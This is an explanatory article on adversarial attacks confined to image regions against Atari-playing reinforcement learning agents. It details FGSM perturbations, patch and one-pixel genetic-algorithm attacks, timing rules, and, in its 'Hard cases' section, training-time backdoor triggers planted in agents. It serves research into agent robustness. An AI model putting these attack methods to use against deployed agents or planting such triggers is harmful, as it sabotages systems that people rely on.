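# Adversarial attacks confined to one region of the image a reinforcement learning agent sees

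## Background: agents that act from pixels and attacks on what they see

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to increase its total reward. In a video game, the agent may see only the picture on the screen, which a neural network turns into a move. As with image classifiers, an attacker can compute a small change to the picture that makes the network choose badly, even where a person would see no difference. The best-known attacks change every pixel, while a masked-region attack can change only the pixels inside a chosen part of the image.

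Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for an attack on a deep reinforcement learning system: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy (the rule that maps observations to actions). Masked-region attacks target the observations after training, when the victim's weights no longer change.

### From the screen to an action

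Atari 2600 games became a common test for these agents after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network design on seven of them from video alone. The design beat earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three.

The console produces 210 by 160 colour pixels, 60 times a second. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 and cropped an 84 by 84 square that roughly covered the playing area. Their 2015 version, quoted in ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), resizes the whole screen to 84 by 84 instead of cropping it, so each resulting pixel covers about two and a half rows and two columns of the original. It also takes the higher value of each pixel across two consecutive frames, because the console draws some objects only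 on even frames and others only on odd ones.

The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. (In 2013, Space Invaders used every third frame instead, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible with every fourth.) A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the pipeline stacks the four most recent processed frames. The observation the network receives is therefore a block of 4 by 84 by 84 numbers, or 28,224 in all. It covers a history of 16 game frames, or about a quarter of a second, as *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains.

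Each processed frame stays in the block for four decisions, moving back one place each time. A single change to a frame before it enters the stack can therefore influence four decisions. An attacker who tampers with the finished block instead can alter the earlier frames as well as the newest one at every step.

Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, the documentation of a widely used software library, still gives 84 by 84 greyscale frames and a frame skip of four as defaults. Some studies use other frame sizes, so a patch's size in pixels is of little use for comparing studies unless the frame size is also given. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels covers 0.23% of an 84 by 84 frame, 0.39% of the 64 by 64 colour frames in *CIVA* (2026), an attack study on agents that learn a model of their environment, and 0.9% of the 42 by 42 frames that Kos and Song (2017) used for Pong in *Delving into Adversarial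 Attacks on Deep Policies*.

A convolutional network then processes the block by sliding small filters across it. In the common version, as described in the ICLR Blog Track guide, the first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, the second has 64 filters of 4 by 4 that move two positions, and the third has 64 filters of 3 by 3 that move one. The result is a 7 by 7 grid of features. Each cell of the grid draws on a 36 by 36 pixel area of the image, and a fully connected layer of 512 units then combines all 49 cells. A change to any pixel that the filters cover, even one in a corner, can therefore in principle affect every output.

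The outputs depend on the training method. The 2013 agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), has one output per action, between 4 and 18 in those games. Each output estimates a Q-value, which is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The DQN picks the action with the largest Q-value, so the same observation always gives the same move.

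Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a network with two heads on shared layers. One head outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. The other head estimates future reward. PPO clips its training objective, which removes the incentive for any one update to change the policy greatly. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) and its asynchronous form, A3C, also use action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

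### Perturbations and how to limit them

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an observation $x$ so that the network receives $x' = x + \delta$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to pose the attacker's problem. The attacker can look for the smallest $\delta$ that changes the output, or set a limit on the size of $\delta$ and look for the one within that limit that changes the output most.

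Either way the attacker needs a measure of size, and the usual measures are norms:

- $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the entries that differ from the original at all.
- $\|\delta\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes.
- $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry.

If the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, whereas a limit on the number of changed pixels allows drastic changes to a few, and some attacks alter only one. None of the four norms depends on *where* the changes fall, so a masked-region attack also needs a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks which pixels the attacker may change.

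An attack depends on what the attacker knows as well as what it can change. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. With black-box access, the attacker has only the victim's inputs and outputs. Definitions of black-box access vary. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a black-box attacker cannot inspect the victim but can play the same unattacked game and train a substitute agent.

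The simplest white-box attack comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $J$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x J$, which takes one backward pass through the network to compute, shows how changing each pixel affects the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

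Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such faint changes matter. If the output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. No single input changes by more than $\epsilon$, however big the image is, but the shift grows with $n$, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. In their experiments, an image classifier for handwritten digits misread 99.9% of its test images at $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

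By the same arithmetic, if an attacker can change only 1% of the pixels, $\epsilon$ has to be a hundred times larger to change a linear model's output by the same amount, assuming the weights inside the region are of average size. An attacker can do better by finding a region where the weights are large. Real agents are not linear, so this is only a rough guide to what to expect.

FGSM needs a correct label for each input, which a game doesn't provide. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that a trained agent plays well and used its preferred action as the label, so that raising the loss pushes the agent away from that action. A DQN puts all its probability on the action with the largest Q-value, and a tiny change to the input nearly always leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore used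 a softmax function to convert the Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack, but the DQN still chose the action with the largest Q-value when it played.

### Why attacking an agent differs from attacking a classifier

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier outputs the wrong label. The nearest equivalent for an agent is an action flip, a change in the action it selects at one step, but a flip may do no harm. Pong has six actions, and Kos and Song checked by hand that these have only three distinct effects, which are up, down and nothing. A flip between two actions with the same effect does not harm the agent.

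The effect of a perturbation also depends on its timing. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show two moments from one game of Pong. At step 25, the ball is far from the paddle and a perturbation has no effect on the reward. At step 84, the ball is close, and a small perturbation changes the agent's action from "up" to "down", so it misses. In a game with lives, a changed action at the wrong moment can lose the agent a life.

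They turned this into an attack by measuring the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions at each step, and attacking only when the gap passed a threshold. They reasoned that when an agent strongly prefers one action, its choice is more likely to affect its reward. Over five Atari games, this reduced reward as much as attacking every step, with a quarter as many attacks. Kos and Song found a similar result using the agent's value estimate. Perturbing Pong frames only when that estimate was high, about 120 times per episode, did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode.

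An agent's mistake changes the game and therefore every later observation, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next image. Schott and colleagues point out that perturbing an observation doesn't change the true state of the game, so it can affect the future only by changing the agent's decision at that step. Lin and colleagues exploited this effect on later states by planning a series of perturbations to steer agents to a game state the attacker chose, and succeeded more than 70% of the time.

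For these reasons, the usual measure of success is the return, the total reward the victim collects over an episode. He and colleagues define the attacker's goal as minimising the return, and they criticise gradient attacks such as FGSM for considering only the current step. Flips are still worth counting because they show whether the perturbation changed the agent's decisions. They are harder to interpret with PPO and A2C, where the agent samples its action at random and can choose differently on two passes over the same observation. *CIVA* handles this by reporting the fall in episode reward alongside the divergence between the action probabilities with and without the attack. An attack can flip most actions in the quiet stretches of a game with little effect on the score, or lose the game by flipping only a few.

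### The whole-frame baseline

The study by Huang and colleagues is the usual point of reference. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for attacks on these agents, credits it as the first systematic demonstration of such attacks. Schott and colleagues mention an earlier result on DQNs by Behzadan and Munir, and Kos and Song independently submitted a study to the same workshop as Huang and colleagues.

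Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders using DQN, A3C and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They then attacked every observation and averaged the return over ten episodes.

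They compared three versions of FGSM. Two spread the change over the whole observation, one limiting the largest change to any entry and the other limiting the Euclidean length of the change. The third limited the total change, a budget that is best used by pushing the most influential entries all the way to black or white until it runs out. To make the comparison fair, they set each version's limit to what a uniform change of $\epsilon$ would use. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the third version's budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 entries from fully black to fully white.

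When the largest change to any pixel was limited, $\epsilon = 0.001$ was enough to cut the return by half or more in many cases. One grey level in an 8-bit image is about 0.004 on the same scale, so saving the attacked frame as an ordinary image file would erase the attack, and a screen or camera with 8-bit output could not deliver it. The attacker has to write directly into the numbers that enter the network. Random noise is much less potent. In the Pong experiments of Kos and Song, noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly hurt the agent, while FGSM succeeded at far lower levels.

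The version with a limit on total change did the most damage for a given $\epsilon$, and it changed a few pixels by a lot. In one Pong example, it drew a false ball below the real one. The DQN agent had picked a good action on the clean frame, but after the attack it missed the ball and lost the point. A person could see that this perturbation is a fake ball and guess its purpose, but couldn't interpret the faint version this way.

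All three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN more so than the others, especially to the faint noise. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz in which even agents trained for robustness remained susceptible.

Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to another. The attacks generally weakened as the attacker knew less, and they were weakest when the two agents were trained with different algorithms. But in most combinations of game and algorithm, the few-pixel attack worked nearly as well across algorithms as it did with full access to the target agent. One plausible reason is that a false ball would mislead any agent trained on the game, whatever its weights, though the study did not test this.

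Changing a few entries strongly can therefore work better than changing the whole image faintly. But this attacker could pick the most damaging entries anywhere in the four frames, adjacent or not, whereas an attacker confined to one region can change only the entries inside it.

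## What a masked-region attack is

An attacker who can reach only part of the image still has to decide what to do with the pixels there. One option is to replace them:

$$o' = (1-M)\odot o + M\odot p$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $M$ is the mask, $p$ is the new content and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attacked image keeps the original pixel where the mask is 0 and uses the pixel from $p$ where it is 1. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used this form against image classifiers. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it against vision-language-action policies, which are robot controllers that map camera images and an instruction to actions.

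The other option is to add a limited change to what is already there:

$$o' = o + M\odot\delta, \qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

The attacker then clips the result to the valid pixel range. Reddy and Gujral (2025) attack an image classifier this way in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*.

For a single observation, replacing the region with $p$ is the same as adding $\delta = p - o$ with $\epsilon$ raised to the full pixel range, so the two forms differ only in how large the change may be. They differ more when the attacker keeps the same content for many steps. A fixed $p$ makes the region look identical in every frame, while a fixed $\delta$ leaves the game partly visible.

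Replacing pixels can also do harm just by hiding something, so a study needs a control patch with meaningless content. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included this control when attacking robot policies that predict how a scene will change. Their patch covered about 6.5% of the input, in a corner of one camera view. One of the policies completed 97.65% of its trials on a standard set of tasks with clean images, 81.45% with random pixels in that corner and none with the optimised patch. Random pixels lowered its success rate by about 16 percentage points, and the optimised content accounts for the rest of the drop.

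The valid pixel range also limits the attack. Karmon and colleagues made patches that covered 2% of an image and were meant to work on any picture. The classifier chose the attacker's class in 74% of tests when they kept the patch's values within the valid range, and in 89% when they didn't. An attacker who writes directly to the network's input can use out-of-range values if nothing clips them, but a screen or a printed sticker can't produce them.

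A masked-region attack is a special case of an observation attack, which *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes as replacing the true observation with another from a set of feasible ones. In a masked-region attack, that set contains only images that match the original at every pixel outside the mask.

### The attacker's other choices

The mask can be a set of scattered pixels or one connected block. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) attack Atari agents with scattered pixels. For each frame they attack, they search jointly for the coordinates and new values of a few pixels, so the search determines the mask. A scattered mask can cover the most influential pixels wherever they are, without including their neighbours as a connected block must.

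A mask can stay in one place or move. Lu and colleagues keep the position, size and content of their patch fixed for the whole episode. Moving a patch is harder because its content may work in only one place. When Karmon and colleagues optimised noise for one image and one position, shifting it by a single pixel restored the classifier's original prediction. They avoided this by choosing a random image and position at every optimisation step, much as Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) had done in *Adversarial Patch* to make a patch that works anywhere in view. When the noise was allowed to take out-of-range values, it produced the attacker's class with at least 90% confidence in 83% of positions on average.

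An Atari agent sees four stacked frames, so the attacker must also choose which of them to change. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) point out that recomputing a perturbation for the whole stack at each step means rewriting the agent's memory, because the agent has already stored the older frames by the time the attacker sees the newest one. They tested two precomputed alternatives that add noise to the whole of each frame as it arrives. One uses different noise for each of the four positions in the stack, and the other uses the same noise in all four.

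An attacker can use different noise for each position in the four-frame stack without rewriting memory if every decision uses four new frames. In the standard pipeline, each frame keeps its noise as it moves back through the stack, so the noise must be the same in all four positions unless the attacker rewrites memory.

The last choice is whether to recompute the content at every step. CopyCAT, an attack that Schott and colleagues describe, computes one perturbation in advance for each action the attacker might want, then adds the chosen one to every observation without recomputing it. In Tekgul and Marchal's Pong experiments, adding precomputed noise took 0.027 milliseconds and running FGSM took 1.3. Both fit into the roughly 16 milliseconds between frames, so memory access was a bigger obstacle for FGSM than speed.

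Fixed noise, computed in advance, did nearly as much damage as FGSM. With changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, FGSM cut a DQN agent's Pong score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. Fixed noise that differed across the stacked frames also cut it to −21, and noise that was the same on every frame cut it to −19.8. In Freeway, the three attacks cut the score from 34 to 0, 2.1 and 4.0, respectively.

Precomputed content can also fail because noise optimised on recorded observations may not suit the situations the attack leads to. Ye and colleagues address this for robot policies by repeatedly running the policy with the current perturbation and updating the perturbation on the states the policy reaches. They freeze the perturbation only for deployment.

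### When a change inside the mask flips the action

A short calculation gives a rough idea of how strong a masked change has to be. Let $z_a(o)$ be the network's output for action $a$, for example its Q-value. Suppose the agent prefers action $a^*$, and the attacker wants a rival action $b$ to overtake it. The margin is the preferred action's lead:

$$m = z_{a^*}(o) - z_b(o)$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of this margin, so that $g_i$ measures how fast the lead grows as pixel $i$ gets brighter. For a small change inside the mask,

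$$\text{new margin} \approx m + \sum_{i\in M} g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker wants this number to be as low as possible. If no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$, the best choice is an FGSM step inside the mask, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its $g_i$. Each pixel then takes $\epsilon|g_i|$ off the lead. The rival catches up when

$$\epsilon \sum_{i\in M} |g_i| \;\ge\; m$$

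At equality the two actions tie, and anything more flips the choice. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives the same ratio of margin to summed gradient for image classifiers, but it sums over the whole image, while a mask limits the sum to pixels inside the region.

With more than two actions, the attacker computes the ratio for each rival action and takes the smallest. The second-best action isn't always the easiest target, because another action may rank lower but be more sensitive to the pixels inside the mask.

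Qu and colleagues use the same margin without gradients. Their search maximises the probability of the most likely alternative action minus that of the original action, and stops as soon as the difference is positive. This guarantees that the agent changes its action if it always takes the most probable one, but a PPO agent that samples its actions may still choose the original.

As an example, take a single 84 by 84 frame, which has 7,056 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Suppose the margin is 0.30 and the absolute gradients add up to 60 over the whole frame. An 8 by 8 patch has 64 pixels, or 0.9% of the area. The change it needs depends on how much of the gradient lies inside it:

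| Region | Summed gradient inside | Change needed per pixel | In grey levels (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 60 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| 8 by 8 patch with 20% of the gradient | 12 | 0.025 | 6.4 |
| 8 by 8 patch with its proportional 0.9% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 141 |

The two patches are the same size, but one needs a faint change and the other needs one 22 times as large, which anyone looking at the screen would notice.

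The second patch might not work, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.5 can't move by 0.55 in either direction, and a black pixel can't get any darker. A pixel's room to brighten and room to darken add up to 1, so if the attacker is equally likely to need either direction, a pixel can move 0.5 on average in the direction needed. Even by pushing every pixel in this patch to its limit, the attacker would reduce the margin of 0.30 by only about 0.27.

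This arithmetic compares masks of different sizes on one trained network. It doesn't apply across networks with different input sizes, because a network with more inputs usually has smaller weights on each. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, at the start of training, vulnerability therefore grows with the square root of the number of inputs, not in proportion to that number as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the pattern persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

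The condition also applies to the full stack of four frames. If the attacker can change each frame separately, the sum runs over all four copies of the region. If the attacker must make the same change in every frame, each pixel's four gradients are added before the absolute value is taken, so opposite signs cancel. Cancellation is likely wherever the network detects motion by comparing one frame with the next. This may be why Tekgul and Marchal, who compute identical noise by averaging the gradient over the frames, found it slightly weaker. Content that stays fixed over many steps has the same weakness, because a pixel change that raises the margin in some observations may lower it in others.

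### Where the linear estimate fails

The condition treats the network as linear near the current observation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that this is exact only for infinitely small changes, and that curvature can dominate for larger ones. The linear term accounted for most of the effect in their experiments, but they deliberately studied changes too faint to see. An attack confined to a small patch usually needs much larger changes, for which the estimate is less reliable.

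Evidence also suggests that networks are not linear in the directions that attackers use. Many networks consist of linear pieces, and the gradient is constant only within each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a normal image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them tends to cross more pieces than a path in a random direction. The gradient at the start of that path may therefore not hold at the end.

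A single gradient step can greatly overstate how much change an attack needs, so the usual remedy is to take several. DeepFool computes the smallest change that would change the label if the network were linear, applies it, and repeats with a new gradient until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations were about five times smaller than those from FGSM, and about ten times smaller on large photographs.

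Repeated steps also help when the attacker can change only part of the image. Reddy and Gujral tried three methods on 50 images while shrinking a central mask. FGSM's success rate fell from 76% on the whole image to 22% with the smallest mask. The rate for projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps under a fixed limit per pixel, fell from 100% to 36%. The Carlini–Wagner attack penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit on them, and its rate fell only from 82% to 72%. The comparison with FGSM isn't quite fair, because FGSM only had to halve the classifier's confidence to count as successful, while the other two had to change the label.

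Reddy and Gujral describe their smallest mask as a quarter of the pixels, but it was probably much smaller. FGSM changes every pixel in the mask by the same amount, so the average change over the image should be proportional to the mask's area. With the smallest mask, the average change fell by 94%, which fits a mask a quarter of the image's width and a quarter of its height, or 6.25% of its area. The masks they label 75% and 50% show the same pattern.

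The linear estimate can also miss an attack. A patch of empty background may have almost no gradient, because brightening it slightly has almost no effect on the agent's output. Drawing a false ball there could still change the action. The condition is useful for comparing regions quickly, but confirming that a particular patch works requires running the network on the altered observation.

### Why "the same total perturbation" is ambiguous

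Giving a patch and a whole-frame attack the same total perturbation seems a natural way to compare them fairly, but the result depends on how one measures the total.

If a whole-frame attack changes each of the 7,056 pixels by 0.01, the changes add up to 70.56 and their Euclidean length is 0.84. To reach the same sum, an attack confined to the 64-pixel patch would have to change each pixel by 1.10, which is more than the distance from black to white. To reach the same Euclidean length, it would have to change each pixel by 0.105. If the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, it can change each by only 0.01.

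If a patch covers a fraction $f$ of the frame and the attack changes every pixel in it equally, each pixel changes by $1/f$ times as much as in an evenly spread whole-frame attack with the same total change, or $1/\sqrt{f}$ times as much if the two attacks have the same Euclidean length. Huang and colleagues used the same conversions to match the budgets of their three whole-frame attacks.

The choice of measure can decide which attack looks stronger. With the gradients from the example above, the whole-frame change of 0.01 removes 0.60 from the margin, twice what a flip requires. The 8 by 8 patch gives these results:

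| What is held equal | Change per pixel in the patch | Margin removed if the patch has 20% of the gradient | Margin removed if it has 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Euclidean length | 0.105 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| Summed change | 1.10 | impossible | impossible |

The patch with 20% of the gradient has twice the effect of the whole-frame attack when both perturbations have the same Euclidean length. If the largest change to any pixel is the same in both attacks instead, the patch has a fifth of the effect and fails to change the agent's action.

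Reddy and Gujral conclude that localised noise is harder to notice, partly because the average change per pixel is lower. But that average includes the pixels the attack left alone. In their FGSM tests, each altered pixel changed by as much as it did without a mask. At the smallest mask, the range of values in the noise grew by 289% with PGD and 114% with Carlini–Wagner, so the noise was more extreme where it appeared.

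Besides the perturbation size, a reader needs to know the fraction of the image a masked-region attack covers, the limit on how much each pixel can change, and the number of frames changed, both within the frame stack and over the episode.

### Hard cases

One group of attacks uses a mask but doesn't belong here because the attacker plants a trigger during training. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) put a printed patch on the floor in front of a small wheeled robot and describe it with exactly the replacement formula. The patch covers 16 by 16 pixels of an 84 by 84 camera image, or 3.6%, and doesn't affect the robot's laser distance readings. But the attacker had also inserted such patches into 5% of the training steps, which taught the robot to turn, stop or drive at an obstacle when it saw a patch. The patch set off the chosen behaviour in 83.5%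 of trials. Without it, the robot still reached its goal in 89.1% of trials.

In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) poisoned the training data of Atari agents so that the agents would take an action chosen by the attacker when a translucent watermark of vertical lines covered a quarter of the frame. For Breakout, they altered 5% of the training observations by at most 8 grey levels out of 255. The trained agents gave the attacker's chosen action an average probability of at least 97% when the watermark appeared.

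In both studies, the attacker created the weakness during training, whereas in a masked-region attack the attacker has to find one in an agent whose training nobody tampered with. The size of a trigger is therefore weak evidence of how large a patch needs to be to mislead an ordinary agent.

An opponent who misleads the victim by moving, as in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), is also outside the definition, because the victim's observations of the game are accurate. A patch stuck to an object is a borderline case, since the region it fills in the image changes as the camera moves.

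Some edits to the meaning of a picture are masked-region attacks and others are not. Darkening, recolouring or rotating the whole frame does not count, because it changes pixels everywhere and a mask made entirely of ones restricts nothing. Erasing the ball in Pong, or drawing a second one, does count if the rest of the frame stays the same.

Finally, some attacks apply a mask to inputs that aren't images. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, train an attacker to pick out the most important of a robot's state variables, such as its joint angles. Their mask is also soft, multiplying the perturbation by $\beta$ for the important variables and by $1-\beta$ for the others. Their formula keeps $\beta$ between 0.5 and about 0.73, so even the variables marked unimportant receive at least about 27%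 of the full perturbation. The flip condition only adds up gradients, so it can still apply to inputs like these if the robot chooses from a fixed list of actions. But joint angles have no area and no neighbouring pixels, so results about them can't show how large a patch must be or where to put it.

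## Changing one pixel or a few

The smallest mask an attacker can use contains one pixel. Su and colleagues tried this on image classifiers in 2017, limiting how many pixels they changed but not by how much. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists their success rates. On one version of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 photographs, changing one pixel changed the label of 64% to 72% of images, depending on the network. On the original version, where the attack was more restricted, the range was 23% to 35%. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the rate was 16% for the one network they tested.

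*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that low-resolution images are more vulnerable because each pixel carries more of the meaning. Atari observations are small, and so are the objects that decide the game, such as the ball in Breakout, which is only a pixel or two across after resizing. But the review's 32 studies all cover computer vision tasks such as classification. The main evidence for game-playing agents is the study by Qu and colleagues, first posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021.

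### How the search finds a pixel

The attacker in this study has black-box access and can see the probability the victim gives to each action. The attacker learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen action alone, because they show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

Let $a^*$ be the action the victim prefers on the clean observation $o$, and let $\pi(a \mid o)$ be the probability it gives to action $a$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, limited to a few pixels, that maximises

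$$F(\delta) = \max_{b \neq a^*} \pi(b \mid o+\delta) - \pi(a^* \mid o+\delta)$$

Suppose the victim gives "up" a probability of 0.70, "down" 0.20 and "stay" 0.10. Before any change, $F$ is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50. If a bright pixel shifts the probabilities to 0.45, 0.48 and 0.07, $F$ rises to 0.03. A positive value means that at least one action is now more probable than "up", so a victim that always takes the most probable action will do something else. A victim that samples its action would still go up 45% of the time, compared with 70% before.

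The same test works for a DQN. A softmax keeps the Q-values in the same order, so $F$ is positive exactly when another action has the largest Q-value.

Qu and colleagues maximise $F$ with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate attack specifies the horizontal position, vertical position and value of every pixel it changes, so a ten-pixel attack has 30 variables. The algorithm keeps a population of ten candidates and runs the victim on each to compute $F$. It then produces new candidates by combining parts of the better ones and making random changes. It stops when a candidate has a positive $F$ or after 400 evaluations.

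That is a small budget for the number of possible changes. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), which studies attacks on classifiers, gives the size of the one-pixel search space as the number of positions times the number of colours a pixel can take. An 84 by 84 greyscale frame with 256 levels therefore allows about 1.8 million single-pixel changes, and 400 evaluations cover 0.02% of them. The study also notes that the one-pixel problem has only weak structure, so a near miss gives the search little guidance about where to look next.

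A high success rate doesn't show that the genetic algorithm is better than random guessing. If one in 200 of the possible changes flipped the agent's action, 400 random guesses would find at least one of them 87% of the time.

A failed search doesn't prove that the victim is safe. *RLGPA* (2026) notes that finding the smallest number of pixels that changes an image classifier's answer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. When Qu and colleagues changed the agent's action by altering four pixels, fewer might have been enough.

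### Which frames to attack

Qu and colleagues choose frames by the entropy of the victim's action probabilities:

$$H(o) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the victim is certain to choose one action. With six actions and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.79. If one action has a probability of 0.95 and the other five have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.28. The attacker skips frames whose entropy is above a threshold and attacks the rest, on the reasoning that a confident choice is likely to matter. In the tests that changed one to ten pixels, the threshold was the mean entropy.

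Lin and colleagues had used a similar rule, but it compared only the most and least preferred actions. Entropy takes every action into account, but it doesn't measure whether changing the victim's action will hurt it. A victim that splits its probability evenly between two equally good moves has an entropy of 0.69, which may well fall below the threshold. The objective rewards making any other action more probable than the original, so the attack could swap one good move for the other.

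The rule has a clearer justification for a DQN than for an agent that learns probabilities directly. Differences between Q-values estimate how much reward a wrong move would lose, so low entropy after a softmax marks frames where the DQN estimates a large loss for most wrong moves. An agent trained with PPO or A2C can give one move a high probability even when the alternatives are nearly as good.

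Attacking frames where the victim strongly prefers one action also makes that action harder to change. The results therefore don't show how often changing one pixel would change the action across all frames. That rate could be higher than on the attacked frames, because the skipped frames include those where the victim had little preference between actions.

### What happened to the scores

The experiments covered six Atari games and four training algorithms, with 30 runs per setting. The number of pixels ranged from one to ten.

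In Breakout, changing one pixel cut the return by more than half for all four algorithms. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's return from 10,000 to 0. Changing four pixels or fewer almost completely fooled most of the agents, so allowing up to ten added little.

The most efficient attack was on the DQN agent in Breakout. Changing one pixel in about six of 535 frames reduced the agent's return from 224 to 13.7, a fall of 94%. By comparison, the timed attack of Lin and colleagues perturbed the whole image in about a quarter of frames.

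In Breakout, the player has five lives and loses one with each miss. Six attacks in an episode are therefore roughly one per life, as one would expect if nearly every attack made the paddle miss. An attacker would probably need to change more frames in a game where the player can undo mistakes.

### What "one pixel" means here

An attack on a single pixel can change its value to almost anything in the valid range, even from black to white. Still, the linear estimate from the earlier worked example suggests that changing a typical pixel shouldn't be enough. In that example, the absolute gradients added up to 60 over 7,056 pixels, an average of 0.0085 each, and the margin was 0.30. A pixel changed from black to white would need a gradient 35 times the average to close that margin. For a one-pixel attack to work, either a few pixels must be far more influential than the rest, or the network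 must respond to a large change in a way its gradient doesn't predict.

In some cases the pixels may work because they look like part of the game. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (2024), which tests search algorithms on the same attack, gives an example from BeamRider in which the agent fires at an enemy straight ahead. After the attack adds a few pixels, the agent becomes more inclined to move left or right. The paper's explanation is that the pixels resemble an incoming bullet. The false ball that Huang and colleagues drew in Pong may have worked the same way.

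The attacker also chooses a new position for every attacked frame, after seeing that frame. Each altered frame fits the definition of a masked-region attack, but the mask can jump across the screen between frames. A small sticker on a screen is closer to a pixel chosen at the start and kept for the whole episode. An attacker restricted to one fixed pixel could do no better than one who can move it, and might do much worse.

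The altered pixel is in the resized input and corresponds to a block of about five pixels on the console's 210 by 160 screen. The boundaries of the two grids don't line up, so changing that block would usually affect neighbouring input pixels too. Many pipelines also take the brighter value of each pixel from two consecutive screen frames. An attacker at the screen would need to alter only one of those frames to brighten an input pixel, but both to darken it.

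It is also unclear how many of the four stacked frames change. The search variables are two coordinates and a value for each pixel, with no frame number, and Qu and colleagues don't specify whether the new value goes into one frame or all four. In the abstract, they put the change in Breakout at 0.01% of the input, which fits either case. Changing one pixel alters 0.014% of the 7,056 pixels in a single frame, and changing it in all four frames alters the same share of the stack's 28,224 values. The figure would be 0.004% only if one changed value were counted against the full stack.

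To change the pixel in all four frames, the attacker must rewrite frames the agent has already stored, which Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for a realistic attacker. If the attacker changes only the newest frame, and the altered frame stays in the stack, the agent sees the changed pixel for four decisions. Six attacked frames could then affect up to 24 decisions.

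The study reports no control with random pixels. Setting one randomly chosen pixel to a random value in the same frames would measure how much damage an arbitrary change does. Keeping the best of 400 such random pixels would measure what the genetic algorithm adds.

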